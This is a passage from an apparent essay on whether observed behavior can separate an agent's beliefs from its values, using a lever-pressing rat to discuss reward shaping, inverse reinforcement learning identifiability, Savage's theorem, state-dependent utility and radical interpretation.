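If Φ is 0 for the rat's empty dish and 10 for the full one, the reward for eating becomes 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. A press fills the dish half the time, so its average reward becomes −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5. The reward for waiting stays at 0. A rat with these new rewards gets nothing from food and enjoys pressing, but it behaves exactly like the original rat as long as both believe that the lever works half the time.

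Shaping is also the only source of ambiguity here when beliefs and the discount factor are fixed. Two reward functions then give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term, a result that Kang credits to Cao and colleagues and to earlier work in econometrics. That leaves one free number for each state, which Cao and colleagues show by counting that four rewards minus two policy numbers leaves two. Raising Φ equally in both states only adds a constant to every reward, so one meaningful free number remains, and changing it moves value between eating and pressing. Each unit that the observer subtracts from the reward for eating the pellet adds 0.45 to the reward for pressing, and the rat's behavior is compatible with every such division.

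The mixtures predict different behavior when the lever breaks and the rat knows it. Both actions then leave the dish empty, so only their immediate rewards matter. In the table, waiting is always worth 0.

| Worth of eating | Worth of pressing | Pressing if the rat believes the lever works | Pressing if the rat knows the lever is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 93% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 93% | 93% |
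| 0 | 3.5 | 93% | 97% |

The middle row is the log-policy reward, which is a shaped version of the original. The rat in the last row presses slightly more after the lever breaks because pellets no longer interrupt it. An observer who sees the rat press 93 percent of the time after the break, and knows the rat has noticed the break, can rule out the first and last rows. If the rat may not have noticed, all three rows remain possible.

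It matters that the observer has attached the bonus to the press itself. Ng and colleagues attach it to the move from one state to another, so a press would earn the bonus only if it filled the dish. In their version, the bonus for pressing disappears when the lever breaks, and the shaped rat gives up just as the original does. The two versions are equivalent while the lever works, because the observer can replace the bonus for filling the dish with its average over presses. That replacement makes pressing appear valuable in itself, and the mistake shows only when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust make the same point about economic forecasts, where rewards that fit past behavior equally well can predict different behavior under new conditions.

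Softmax policies are relatively informative, because how often the agent takes each action shows how strongly it prefers that action. An agent that always takes its best action reveals only which action has the highest expected value, not by how much, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. For such agents, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues by describing every change of reward that leaves the best policies unchanged in a given task.

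*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguities that matter from those that don't. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, changes only the units. An agent that is indifferent to everything is a harder case, because any behavior is optimal for it, however many environments it is observed in. Amin and Singh set this case aside and show that a well-chosen series of environments can determine the reward up to those changes of units. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments are enough for softmax agents. Disconnecting a lever creates a second environment, but these results assume that the agent knows which environment it is in.

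### What beliefs alone can and cannot explain

Values are more flexible than beliefs as explanations of behavior. In the lever model, the agent presses when w + v·D > c. If it doesn't care about pellets (v = 0) and w is greater than c, it presses whatever it believes. If w = 0, it presses only when v·D > c. Since the contingency D can't exceed 1, an agent with w = 0 that presses for a pellet must value the pellet at more than c. If pellets are worth nothing to that agent, v·D is zero for every possible belief, and it never presses. The outcome may also be something the agent wants to avoid. If v = −10 and the agent believes that pressing lowers the chance of a shock from 1 to 0.5, then D = −0.5 and the press is worth 5.

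The same holds in a larger problem. Suppose pressing gives a reward of −1 in every state and everything else gives 0. Then all states are equally good, so beliefs about the next state make no difference. An optimal agent never presses. A softmax agent that can press or wait presses 27 percent of the time, whatever it believes.

This doesn't make the reward explanation more probable. Some reward could have been found to fit any behavior, so finding one that fits the observed behavior is weak evidence for that explanation. The belief explanation is easier to test because it assumes that the agent cares about some outcome, and an experimenter can look for that outcome.

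The asymmetry also depends on allowing rewards for actions. Amin and Singh assign rewards only to states, a common simplification. Under that assumption, a rat can't value the act of pressing unless the description of the state includes the fact that it is pressing. Before looking at any data, an observer who makes this assumption has ruled out the possibility that the rat values pressing.

Statistical decision theory has a theorem about what beliefs can explain when values are fixed. The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, concerns an agent that doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. The agent chooses a rule for acting on what it observes, and each rule has an expected loss in each world. One rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is never higher and is lower in at least one world. The standard finite version has these conditions:

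- There are finitely many possible worlds.
- The losses are given, and the agent may choose between rules at random.
- The set of achievable combinations of expected losses is bounded below and contains its lower boundary.

Then every rule that isn't optimal for some prior over the worlds is dominated by one that is, so every undominated rule is optimal for some prior. With infinitely many worlds, the theorem needs further conditions, and some undominated rules may only be limits of rules that are optimal for a prior.

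In the lever example, the lever either delivers a pellet on half of presses or is dead. A pellet is worth 10 and each press subtracts 1. One press therefore gains 4 on average if the lever works and loses 1 if it is dead, while waiting gains nothing. Neither choice dominates, and pressing is optimal for any agent that assigns at least a 0.2 probability to the lever working. If pellets are worthless, pressing loses 1 whether or not the lever works, so waiting dominates and no prior makes pressing optimal.

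The theorem also covers stubborn agents, such as one that follows the rule "press a thousand times, whatever happens." If the lever works, this rule does better than any rule that might stop early, so no rule dominates it. Some prior must therefore make it optimal, and certainty that the lever works is one such prior. So an observer who knows that the agent wants pellets can always explain a finite run of persistence by a sufficiently confident belief that the lever works.

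The theorem doesn't imply that the agent has such a belief, because an agent can follow the rule for any reason, including that it likes pressing. The theorem also takes the losses as given, so an observer who doesn't know what the agent values can't use it to infer the agent's beliefs. Savage's theorem is an attempt to derive both beliefs and values from choices between bets, under its own assumptions.

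### Agents that may be irrational

So far, we have assumed that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs. Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), any such method needs a *behavioral model*, an account of how rewards lead to actions, and most methods assume some form of noisy optimality. People depart from noisy optimality in systematic ways.

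*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. It describes the agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy and how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing.

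Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to a machine that is supposed to serve the person. They show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function compatible with the person's behavior.

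One might reply that a planner that ignores its input is a silly explanation, and that a preference for simple explanations would remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and construct three degenerate pairs. For a rat that always presses, these are:

- The rat wants nothing, and its planner outputs "press" regardless.
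- The rat gets a reward of 1 for pressing and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The rat gets −1 for pressing and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few more instructions than the policy, so they are all nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be.

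Another pair reverses the agent's values. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. For example, a person who wants money and is fairly good at getting it has the same policy as a person who hates money and is equally good at getting it. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't reliably use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite.

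Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that the pair most people would regard as right is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of such effects, and a correct pair would have to settle which of them count as errors. People from different cultures disagree about that, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. The main argument doesn't need the conjecture, because if the degenerate pairs are already close to the minimum complexity, the right pair can't be much simpler.

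In this framework, false beliefs are part of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann list them among the human limitations that a planner has to represent, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) likewise includes the transition probabilities in the behavioral model. A rat that presses a lever that no longer delivers pellets may combine a desire for pellets with a planner that models the lever as working, or a liking for pressing with a planner that correctly models the lever as not working. Both pairs are compatible with the pressing, so the framework applies to the problem of choosing between them.

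It also covers many other planners, and the theorem depends on them. If we allow only planners that do the best they can given some set of beliefs, Theorem 1 fails, because no beliefs lead such a planner to press when pressing is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. But a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, and 0 for anything else, makes its policy optimal under all beliefs. So when an agent's only fault is a false belief, its behavior rules out some values, but it rules out no beliefs unless the observer assumes something about the values.

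The lever model also allows a version of the reversed pair, because v·D stays the same if both v and D change sign. A rat that values pellets at 10, with D = 0.5, behaves at the lever like a rat that values them at −10, with D = −0.5, which dislikes the pellets and believes that pressing keeps them away. Seeing the rat eat the pellets would count against the second explanation, assuming rats don't eat what they dislike.

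### Objections and replies

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a language built for the purpose, the right pair could have the one-character program "0" and every rival could have a very long one. They argue that in a reasonable language, operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers should be short, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A language that gave the right pair the shortest program would also need information about which pair is right, and the policy doesn't supply it.

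The few extra instructions can matter a lot, because under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten bits make it about a thousand times less likely. A degenerate pair could therefore be close to the minimum length and still be much less probable than the shortest pair. This helps identify the right pair only if it is the shorter one, which Armstrong and Mindermann doubt. It helps least with reversed signs, because a program that minimizes reward need be no longer than one that maximizes it.

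Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann find that versions of the degenerate pairs remain simple even when the measure also counts running time. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function leaves the pair in which the agent wants nothing, and limiting only the complexity of the planner leaves the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but an observer could meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

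Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and few people doubt that they can separate the two. The same argument might seem to rule this out, because someone could construct a degenerate "law" that outputs the whole history of the world. But physicists can start many systems under the same laws from different conditions, and they can usually measure those conditions independently. The corresponding experiment on a rat would change its beliefs and leave its values alone. To know that the experiment had done this, the experimenter would need a measure of belief that did not already assume what the rat values.

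A more direct objection is that nobody would accept the degenerate planners. People constantly attribute beliefs and desires to each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share what they call *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They claim that people don't get these assumptions from observing behavior alone, and they hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

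Such assumptions rule out the rat that wants nothing and the rat that pursues what it hates. They don't obviously distinguish the rat that believes the lever still works from the rat that values pressing it, because animals do hold outdated beliefs and may also enjoy some of the things they do. Deciding between these two would take a more specific assumption, such as how quickly this rat learns or whether rats ever press levers for fun.

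The remaining objection is that an observer can use evidence other than behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who holds three kings and two tens. Her opponent Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either one, given the belief that accompanies it.

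Seeing the procedure Alice follows could settle whether she wants to win or lose. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or she might estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it is below one half. In practice, people would identify her procedure by watching her play other hands, such as ones where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would already rely on normative assumptions about her.

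The two versions of the procedure are easy to tell apart because the programmer labeled one variable as the chance of winning. If that label were wrong and the variable actually tracked the chance of losing, the first procedure would belong to an Alice who wanted Bob to win. A brain has no such labels, which makes its procedure harder to interpret. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of a person's brain would help without a function that extracts the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from a snapshot of the model.

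## Whether choices between bets reveal beliefs

Decision theory seems to contradict the results about policies. Two of its founders, Frank Ramsey and L. J. Savage, held that an agent's choices between bets can reveal both what it believes and what it wants, as long as those choices are consistent in certain ways. If they were right, an experimenter could learn whether a rat believes its lever works by letting the rat bet on it.

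Ramsey's method, from an essay published in 1931, starts with something like a coin toss. One gamble gives a pellet on heads and water on tails, and a second gamble swaps the prizes. If the agent prefers pellets to water but doesn't mind which gamble it gets, it must think heads and tails are equally likely. The experimenter can then use the coin to measure values. If the agent is indifferent between a prize and an even chance of a pellet or nothing, the prize is worth half as much to the agent as a pellet. The experimenter can use those values to measure other beliefs. If the agent is also indifferent between the same prize and "a pellet if the lever works, otherwise nothing", it thinks the lever has a 0.5 chance of working.

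### What Savage's theorem claims

Savage's theorem of 1954 extends this to a whole system of preferences. It uses a set of *states*, which are the possibilities the agent is uncertain about, and a set of *consequences*, which are what the agent may end up with. An *act* is a rule that gives a consequence for each state, such as "water if the lever works, nothing if it is dead". The axioms require, among other things, that:

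- The agent can rank all acts, and its ranking contains no cycles.
- States in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to which act the agent prefers.
- If the agent prefers one consequence to another, it prefers it in every state that matters to its choices.
- If the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, it would do so whatever the prize.

An agent that satisfies the full list prefers whichever act f has the highest value of

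Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where p is a probability function, u is a utility function and the sum runs over states. The uniqueness claim is that only one p fits the agent's preferences, and that u can change only in its zero and its unit, like a temperature scale. Savage's own theorem needs infinitely many states, but similar theorems cover finite cases.

Offering a rat bets on whether a lever still works looks like a way to test why it keeps pressing. The rat could place its bets by poking its nose into one of two holes, so that any liking for the lever would not affect them. If its bets showed that it believed the lever no longer worked, and it kept pressing anyway, a false belief could not explain the pressing.

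### Prizes that are worth more in some states than in others

The uniqueness claim assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains what happens without this assumption. The sum contains only products of probability and utility, so an observer can replace p with other probabilities q and make up for the change in the utilities:

p(s) u(f(s)) = q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) u(f(s)).

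For example, one rat thinks the lever is equally likely to be dead or working, and water is worth 1 to it in both states. A second rat thinks the lever is dead with probability 0.8 and working with probability 0.2. Water is worth 0.625 to this rat if the lever is dead and 2.5 if it works, perhaps because a working lever means a meal of dry pellets. A bet that pays water only if the lever is dead is worth 0.5 to both rats, and so is a bet that pays water only if the lever works, so the rats make the same choices between all such bets. An experimenter who assumed that water was always worth the same would conclude that the second rat thought the two states equally likely, when it is 80 percent sure the lever is dead.

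More evidence would not distinguish the two rats. If a working lever fails half the time, each failed press doubles the odds that the lever is dead, so the first failure raises them from 1:1 to 2:1 for the first rat and from 4:1 to 8:1 for the second. The two rats would still make the same bets as each other. They would also stop pressing at the same time if the value of pellets and the burden of effort vary between states in the same proportion as the value of water.

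This freedom is almost unlimited. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that an observer could assign equal probabilities to all states for every agent that satisfies the axioms, however differently the agents bet, provided that every state matters to their choices. Bets do show that an agent gives some probability to any state in which it cares what it gets, but they show more about desire. According to Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, changing the assigned probabilities in this way preserves the agent's ranking of prizes, and of the differences between them, within each state that matters to it. The only change to the desires attributed to the agent is in how a unit of value in one state compares with a unit in another.

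The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage about a Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist lets him bet up to $100 on the outcome. If she lives, $x is worth x to him. The table lists four ways he might value money if she dies.

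| Mr. Smith as a widower | Worth of $x if she dies | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | It depends on the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She has a 2/3 chance of living |

The cautious Mr. Smith would rather win $100 if his wife lives and a one-in-five draw also comes up than win $100 if she dies. The first bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and the second is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a $9 prize, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers to bet on her death. He and the ascetic Mr. Smith each violate one of Savage's axioms, which gives the theorist some warning, but the devastated and downhearted versions satisfy all of them. The theorist would conclude that the downhearted man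 gives his wife a two-in-three chance of living, when he actually gives her one in two.

An agent pressing a lever could be in the same position as the devastated Mr. Smith, with nothing mattering to it if the lever is dead, not even wasted effort. It would bet as if it were certain that the lever works. It would also keep pressing as long as it thought the lever had any chance of working, because the effort matters to it only if the lever works, and then pressing is worth the effort. So it would persist without holding a false belief or valuing the press itself.

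Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same point with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if a certain bill passes and half a euro if it fails, and an agent is indifferent between winning $1 if the bill passes and winning $1 if it fails. From its bets in dollars, we would infer that it gives the bill a 1/2 chance of passing. But a euro will be worth $1 if the bill passes and $2 if it fails, so the agent values a euro bet on failure twice as much as a euro bet on passage. From its bets in euros, we would infer a 1/3 chance of passing. Both sets of bets satisfy Savage's axioms. To choose between the two answers, the theorist has to know which currency, if either, is worth the same to the agent whether the bill passes or fails, and the bets don't reveal that.

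Mrs. Smith may decide whether to have the operation based on her husband's opinion, so it matters to her whether he thinks her chance is 1/2 or 2/3. This is a reason to doubt that these are only different ways of describing the same state of mind. *Realism and representations in decision theory* likewise argues that representations can determine the same preferences without all being psychologically equivalent. The philosopher Donald Davidson, by contrast, compared some indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*.

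### Where the value of pressing goes

Savage assigns utility to consequences, not to acts. In his terms, pressing is just the rule "a pellet if the lever works, nothing if it is dead", which leaves out the lever model's intrinsic value w. The theorist can include w by redescribing the consequences as "a pellet, and having pressed", "no pellet, and having pressed", and so on. Savage proposed the same kind of redescription for Mr. Smith, whose consequences would become "$50, and the operation has failed" or "$50, and the operation has succeeded".

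The repair makes the theorem harder to apply, because Savage requires preferences over every rule from states to consequences. With two states of the lever and four consequences, there are 16 rules. In eight of them the agent presses in one state and not in the other, which it can't choose to do unless it knows which state it is in. Mr. Smith would likewise have to rank an act that gives him "$50, and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Baccelli adds that this way of describing consequences rules out state-dependent utility from the start, though the theory should be able to express it.

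An experimenter could arrange the other eight rules by supplying or withholding pellets by hand. One comparison among them is between pressing and not pressing when no pellet comes in either state. If the agent expects no pellet and still presses, it must value the press at more than its effort. Savage's theory takes that expectation for granted, because it identifies an act with the rule that the theorist writes down. But the original question is whether a persistent agent understands its press in that way.

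Hattiangadi and Stefánsson identify a related difficulty in applying Savage's theory. The theorist must choose states whose probabilities the agent believes are independent of its actions. "A pellet will arrive" qualifies if the rat thinks the lever no longer works, but not if it thinks pressing brings pellets. The theorist therefore needs to know something about what the rat believes about the lever before starting the measurement.

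### Lewis's argument and the theorems

Philosophers call the general problem *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what someone believes and wants from the physical facts alone. David Lewis argued in 1983 that an agent's choices and sensory evidence are consistent with many interpretations. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021), Elliott reconstructs Lewis's argument and defends its conclusion.

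In this argument, possible worlds belong to the same cell only if they don't differ in anything the agent does or senses. In Elliott's example, a cell contains three worlds with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values 3, 6 and 9. Its total probability is 0.6 and its probability-weighted average value is 7. A rival interpretation gives these worlds probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values 7, 7 and 5, with the same total and average. The agent's choices depend only on those two numbers for each cell, so the two interpretations predict the same choices, whatever evidence the agent receives.

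The believer and the valuer can form such a pair. The agent in the earlier example valued each press at 1.5 because pellets might be falling into a closed store. If the store stays closed forever, the agent may still care about the pellets, as people care about what happens after their deaths. A rival interpretation is that the agent is certain the store is empty and values the press itself at 1.5. Nothing the agent ever does or sees will distinguish these two interpretations.

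Lewis's solution was to admit only *eligible* interpretations. Among those that fit equally well, the correct one ascribes attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life. This rules out the strangest interpretations, such as one in which an agent that has seen only green emeralds is certain that all the others are blue. Elliott notes that Lewis said little about what the restrictions on eligibility are. They help less with the closed store, because a hope of hidden pellets and a fondness for pressing can both be reasonable.

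Elliott reconciles Savage's theorem with Lewis's view by arguing that the theorem starts from a complete ranking of acts, which choices don't supply. A choice shows only which of the available options the agent likes best. To learn how an agent ranks the 83rd and 84th best of a hundred options, an observer would have to know which it would choose if it had only those two. If the agent didn't realize the other options were gone, it would have no reason to behave differently. If it did realize, its beliefs would have changed, perhaps drastically, and its choice would reflect the new beliefs. Elliott allows that small restrictions on the options may leave the agent's beliefs mostly unchanged, so the objection is weaker for a laboratory choice between two levers.

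In *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, Schwarz (2012) is more favorable to the theorems. He thinks the crucial issue is how to distinguish one act or outcome from another. If an agent can choose between a bet on green emeralds and a bet on blue ones, and winning either gives exactly the same outcome, its choice shows which color it thinks more likely. Schwarz considers Savage's acts unrealistic, but he suspects that a theory that evaluates acts by what they cause would need few further constraints for bets to reveal such beliefs. He ends by asking what would follow if the utility of a state were generally independent of the choices that led to it.

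An agent that values pressing violates that condition, because it prefers a world in which it pressed to an otherwise identical world in which it did not. The nose-poke bets avoid this violation. If water is worth the same to the rat whether or not the lever works, those bets reveal its belief about the lever, and its pressing then reveals what else it values. The experimenter needs evidence from outside the bets that the water's value to the rat doesn't depend on whether the lever works.

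Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are more pessimistic. They argue that anyone who uses the existing theorems for radical interpretation faces a *trilemma* of unacceptable results: the theorem may leave the agent's beliefs underdetermined, demand more consistency or more preferences than any real agent has, or require information that cannot be inferred from the physical facts. Savage's theorem requires preferences about *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. A person who thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone would need a preference about an act with the same consequence whether or not that happens. Elliott replies that an agent that distinguishes only two or three consequences might well have acts that guarantee each one. A simple lever-presser could be such an agent, but not if the theorist includes "having pressed" in the consequences.

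Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids constant acts. It treats acts, states and consequences alike as propositions, each with a probability and a value, so the proposition that the agent presses can have a value of its own. The value of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Different pairs of probabilities and values can then represent the same preferences. If P and V fit and the average value of all worlds is 0, then so do

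P′(X) = P(X)(1 + kV(X))

V′(X) = V(X)(1 + k)/(1 + kV(X))

for any number k greater than −1 that keeps 1 + kV(X) positive for every proposition X.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.4 to the lever working, with value 1, and 0.6 to its being dead, with value −2/3. Setting k = 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 and the values to 1 and −1.5. The agent's ranking of all propositions stays the same, but it thinks the lever is probably dead on the first interpretation and probably works on the second. If the agent's values had no upper or lower limit, only k = 0 would be allowed, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's values are like that.

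They also reject two repairs as tools for radical interpretation. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions the agent finds more likely, but these are beliefs the observer was supposed to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals. For example, a guest might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef, but no choice between meals would reveal this preference.

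### Asking about impossible choices

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a method that can recover the beliefs of three of the four Mr. Smiths. As Baccelli explains, they ask the agent for its preferences between lotteries over outcomes such as "$100, and the operation has succeeded" and "$0, and the operation has failed". Each lottery specifies the chance of each outcome, so the agent's opinion about the operation doesn't affect its answers. The answers therefore show how much the agent values money when the operation has succeeded and when it has failed.

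The theorist then divides the value of each ordinary bet by the worth of an extra dollar in the state where the bet pays. For the downhearted Mr. Smith, a bet of $x on his wife's survival is worth 0.5x and one on her death is worth 0.25x. The lotteries show that an extra dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. Dividing 0.5 by 1 and 0.25 by 0.5 gives equal probabilities, which is what he believes. The division is valid only if his preferences about money within each state are the same in the bets and the lotteries. If her death would leave him too devastated to care about money, the method can't recover his probability, but it does show this indifference, so he need not think her death impossible.

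These preferences are between alternatives that no agent could be offered as a choice. Mr. Smith, for example, cannot be offered a choice between his wife certainly living and certainly dying, because he would have to act on two incompatible beliefs. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs such preferences when the agent has no influence over the event. A person could compare "water, and the lever works" with "water, and the lever is dead", but a rat could not. An experimenter who relied on the person's answers would no longer be working from choices alone.

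### Agents that can influence the event

The economist Jacques Drèze found a way to separate beliefs from values using only choices. It applies to agents that can affect what they are betting on, such as an archer betting on his own shot. This influence usually makes beliefs harder to measure, because an archer who will win $100 by missing can miss on purpose, but Drèze saw that the influence also provides extra information.

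Say that an archer's choices fit a 0.5 chance of hitting the target under one set of stakes and a 0.8 chance when he has more to gain from a hit, with money worth the same to him either way. On a rival interpretation, money is worth λ₁ times as much after a hit and λ₂ times as much after a miss. This interpretation has to divide the probabilities by those factors, and the results must add up to 1 under both sets of stakes:

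0.5/λ₁ + 0.5/λ₂ = 1

0.8/λ₁ + 0.2/λ₂ = 1

The only solution is λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Without influence, there would be only the first equation, which has many solutions, including the second rat's values of 0.625 and 2.5. Baccelli proves a general version, which requires the archer's choices to involve as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

Baccelli also shows that extra equations can come from sources other than influence. Some agents consider several probability distributions and judge each act by the one that makes it look worst. They effectively use different probabilities for different acts, so their choices can sometimes determine their beliefs too. If an agent instead maximizes expected utility with a single probability distribution, as Savage's theory recommends, its choices don't provide extra equations in this way.

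The method assumes that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on which act produced it, so it can fail if the archer finds it tiring to aim well. *Expected Utility in 3D* describes an agent that values money at face value and gives three states the probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. To this agent, an act that pays $49, $25 or $1 in those states is worth $25. The act is also worth $25 to an agent that shifts the probabilities in its favor, to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and values money by its square root, as it might if shifting them took effort. When the gain from influence and the change in utility cancel for every act, the agent's choices satisfy Savage's axioms even though it influences the states, and its beliefs are as hard to identify as before.

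Drèze's method relies on the agent's influence over events, and a working lever gives a lever-presser influence over the arrival of pellets. But the method also requires that utility not depend on the act itself, and pressing takes effort and may have intrinsic value. To apply the method, the experimenter would have to assume that pressing has no more intrinsic value than not pressing, which would rule out in advance that the agent values pressing for its own sake.

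The experimenter can avoid this by offering two levers that look and feel the same, take the same effort and once produced pellets at different rates. If the agent values both presses equally, w and c cancel when it compares them. With v = 10 and believed contingencies of 0.5 and 0.1, the agent prefers the better lever by 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4, whatever w is, and will accept up to 4 units of extra effort to press it. This measures the difference between the agent's two beliefs but not w. If the agent later keeps pressing but no longer prefers either lever, it may value pressing or believe that both levers work equally well.

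## Assumptions under which beliefs and rewards can be estimated together

Economists and computer scientists routinely estimate people's beliefs and desires from their behavior. They get a unique answer by adding assumptions to the data. These methods have difficulty explaining why an agent persists after an action has stopped working, because the agent may wrongly believe that it still works, and some of the usual assumptions exclude that possibility.

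The rat with the dish is a convenient test. It values a pellet at 10 and each press at -1. When the dish is empty and the lever works half the time, it presses 93 percent of the time. Then the lever breaks, but the rat doesn't notice and keeps pressing at the same rate. A good method should lead an observer to conclude that the rat dislikes pressing and falsely believes the lever still works.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

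Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's probabilities for what will happen next equal the real ones. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Under it, researchers can count how often each action leads to each result, treat those frequencies as the agent's beliefs, and then estimate only the rewards.

The observer assumes from the start that the rat has no false beliefs. After the break, pressing no longer fills the dish, so the observer concludes that the rat expects nothing from pressing. The rat still presses 93 percent of the time, so the observer infers that it likes the press itself and estimates the value of a press at 2.6. The actual value to the rat is −1. Under this assumption, the observer would attribute some liking for pressing to any rat that pressed more than half the time.

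Researchers can assume rational expectations without stating it. *Model-free* methods learn rewards from recorded sequences of states and actions and never estimate transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still depend on rational expectations, since they use what happened next in the recording as a sample of what the agent expected. A developer who applied one to an AI system's behavior after the link between an action and its outcome was broken would conclude that the system valued the action, and might not realize that this conclusion depended on an assumption about beliefs.

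Rational expectations, the assumption that the rat's beliefs are correct, is more plausible before the lever breaks, when the rat has had days to learn how often it works. But even if the beliefs are correct, the same behavior fits many ways of dividing value between eating and pressing, so economists usually also assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even when the model fits the behavior perfectly. For example, an observer who sets the reward for waiting to 0 in both states has assumed that food is worthless, because the rat eats while it waits at a full dish. The estimated reward for pressing then rises to 3.5.

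Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in which readers could quit at any episode. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, so it is reasonable to set the value of quitting to 0. Suppose the rat could also leave for good, with nothing to gain or lose afterward. How often it left a full dish and an empty one would reveal the values V(full) and V(empty) that it places on being in each state. Its pressing would then reveal the sum

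r + 0.9 × D × (V(full) − V(empty)),

where r is the reward for the press itself and D is the believed contingency. The observer would still need to know D to find r.

### Assuming that rewards are known

An observer can instead assume the rewards and solve for the beliefs. If a pellet has a reward of 10 and a press has a reward of −1, a rat that presses 93 percent of the time must think that a press fills the dish half the time. This is correct for our rat, but the observer would infer the same belief for a rat that knew the lever no longer worked and enjoyed pressing it.

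Assuming known rewards is reasonable in professional tennis because players have strong reasons to want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) examines how elite players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. As Rawat and Rust explain, the analysis gives the server a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. It also restricts the form of the server's beliefs.

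If tennis players mix their three serve directions as game theory recommends, each direction should give the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise the server could do better by using the best direction more often. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the elite players they analyzed. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent by choosing better directions, if Djokovic did not adapt.

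To find out why players serve this way, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which the server plans for the whole game, only the current point, or only the current serve. The current-point model usually fit best. Given the beliefs estimated with that model, the players' serves were close to optimal. They concluded that the players were mainly wrong about their own and their opponents' strengths and weaknesses, rather than unable to optimize.

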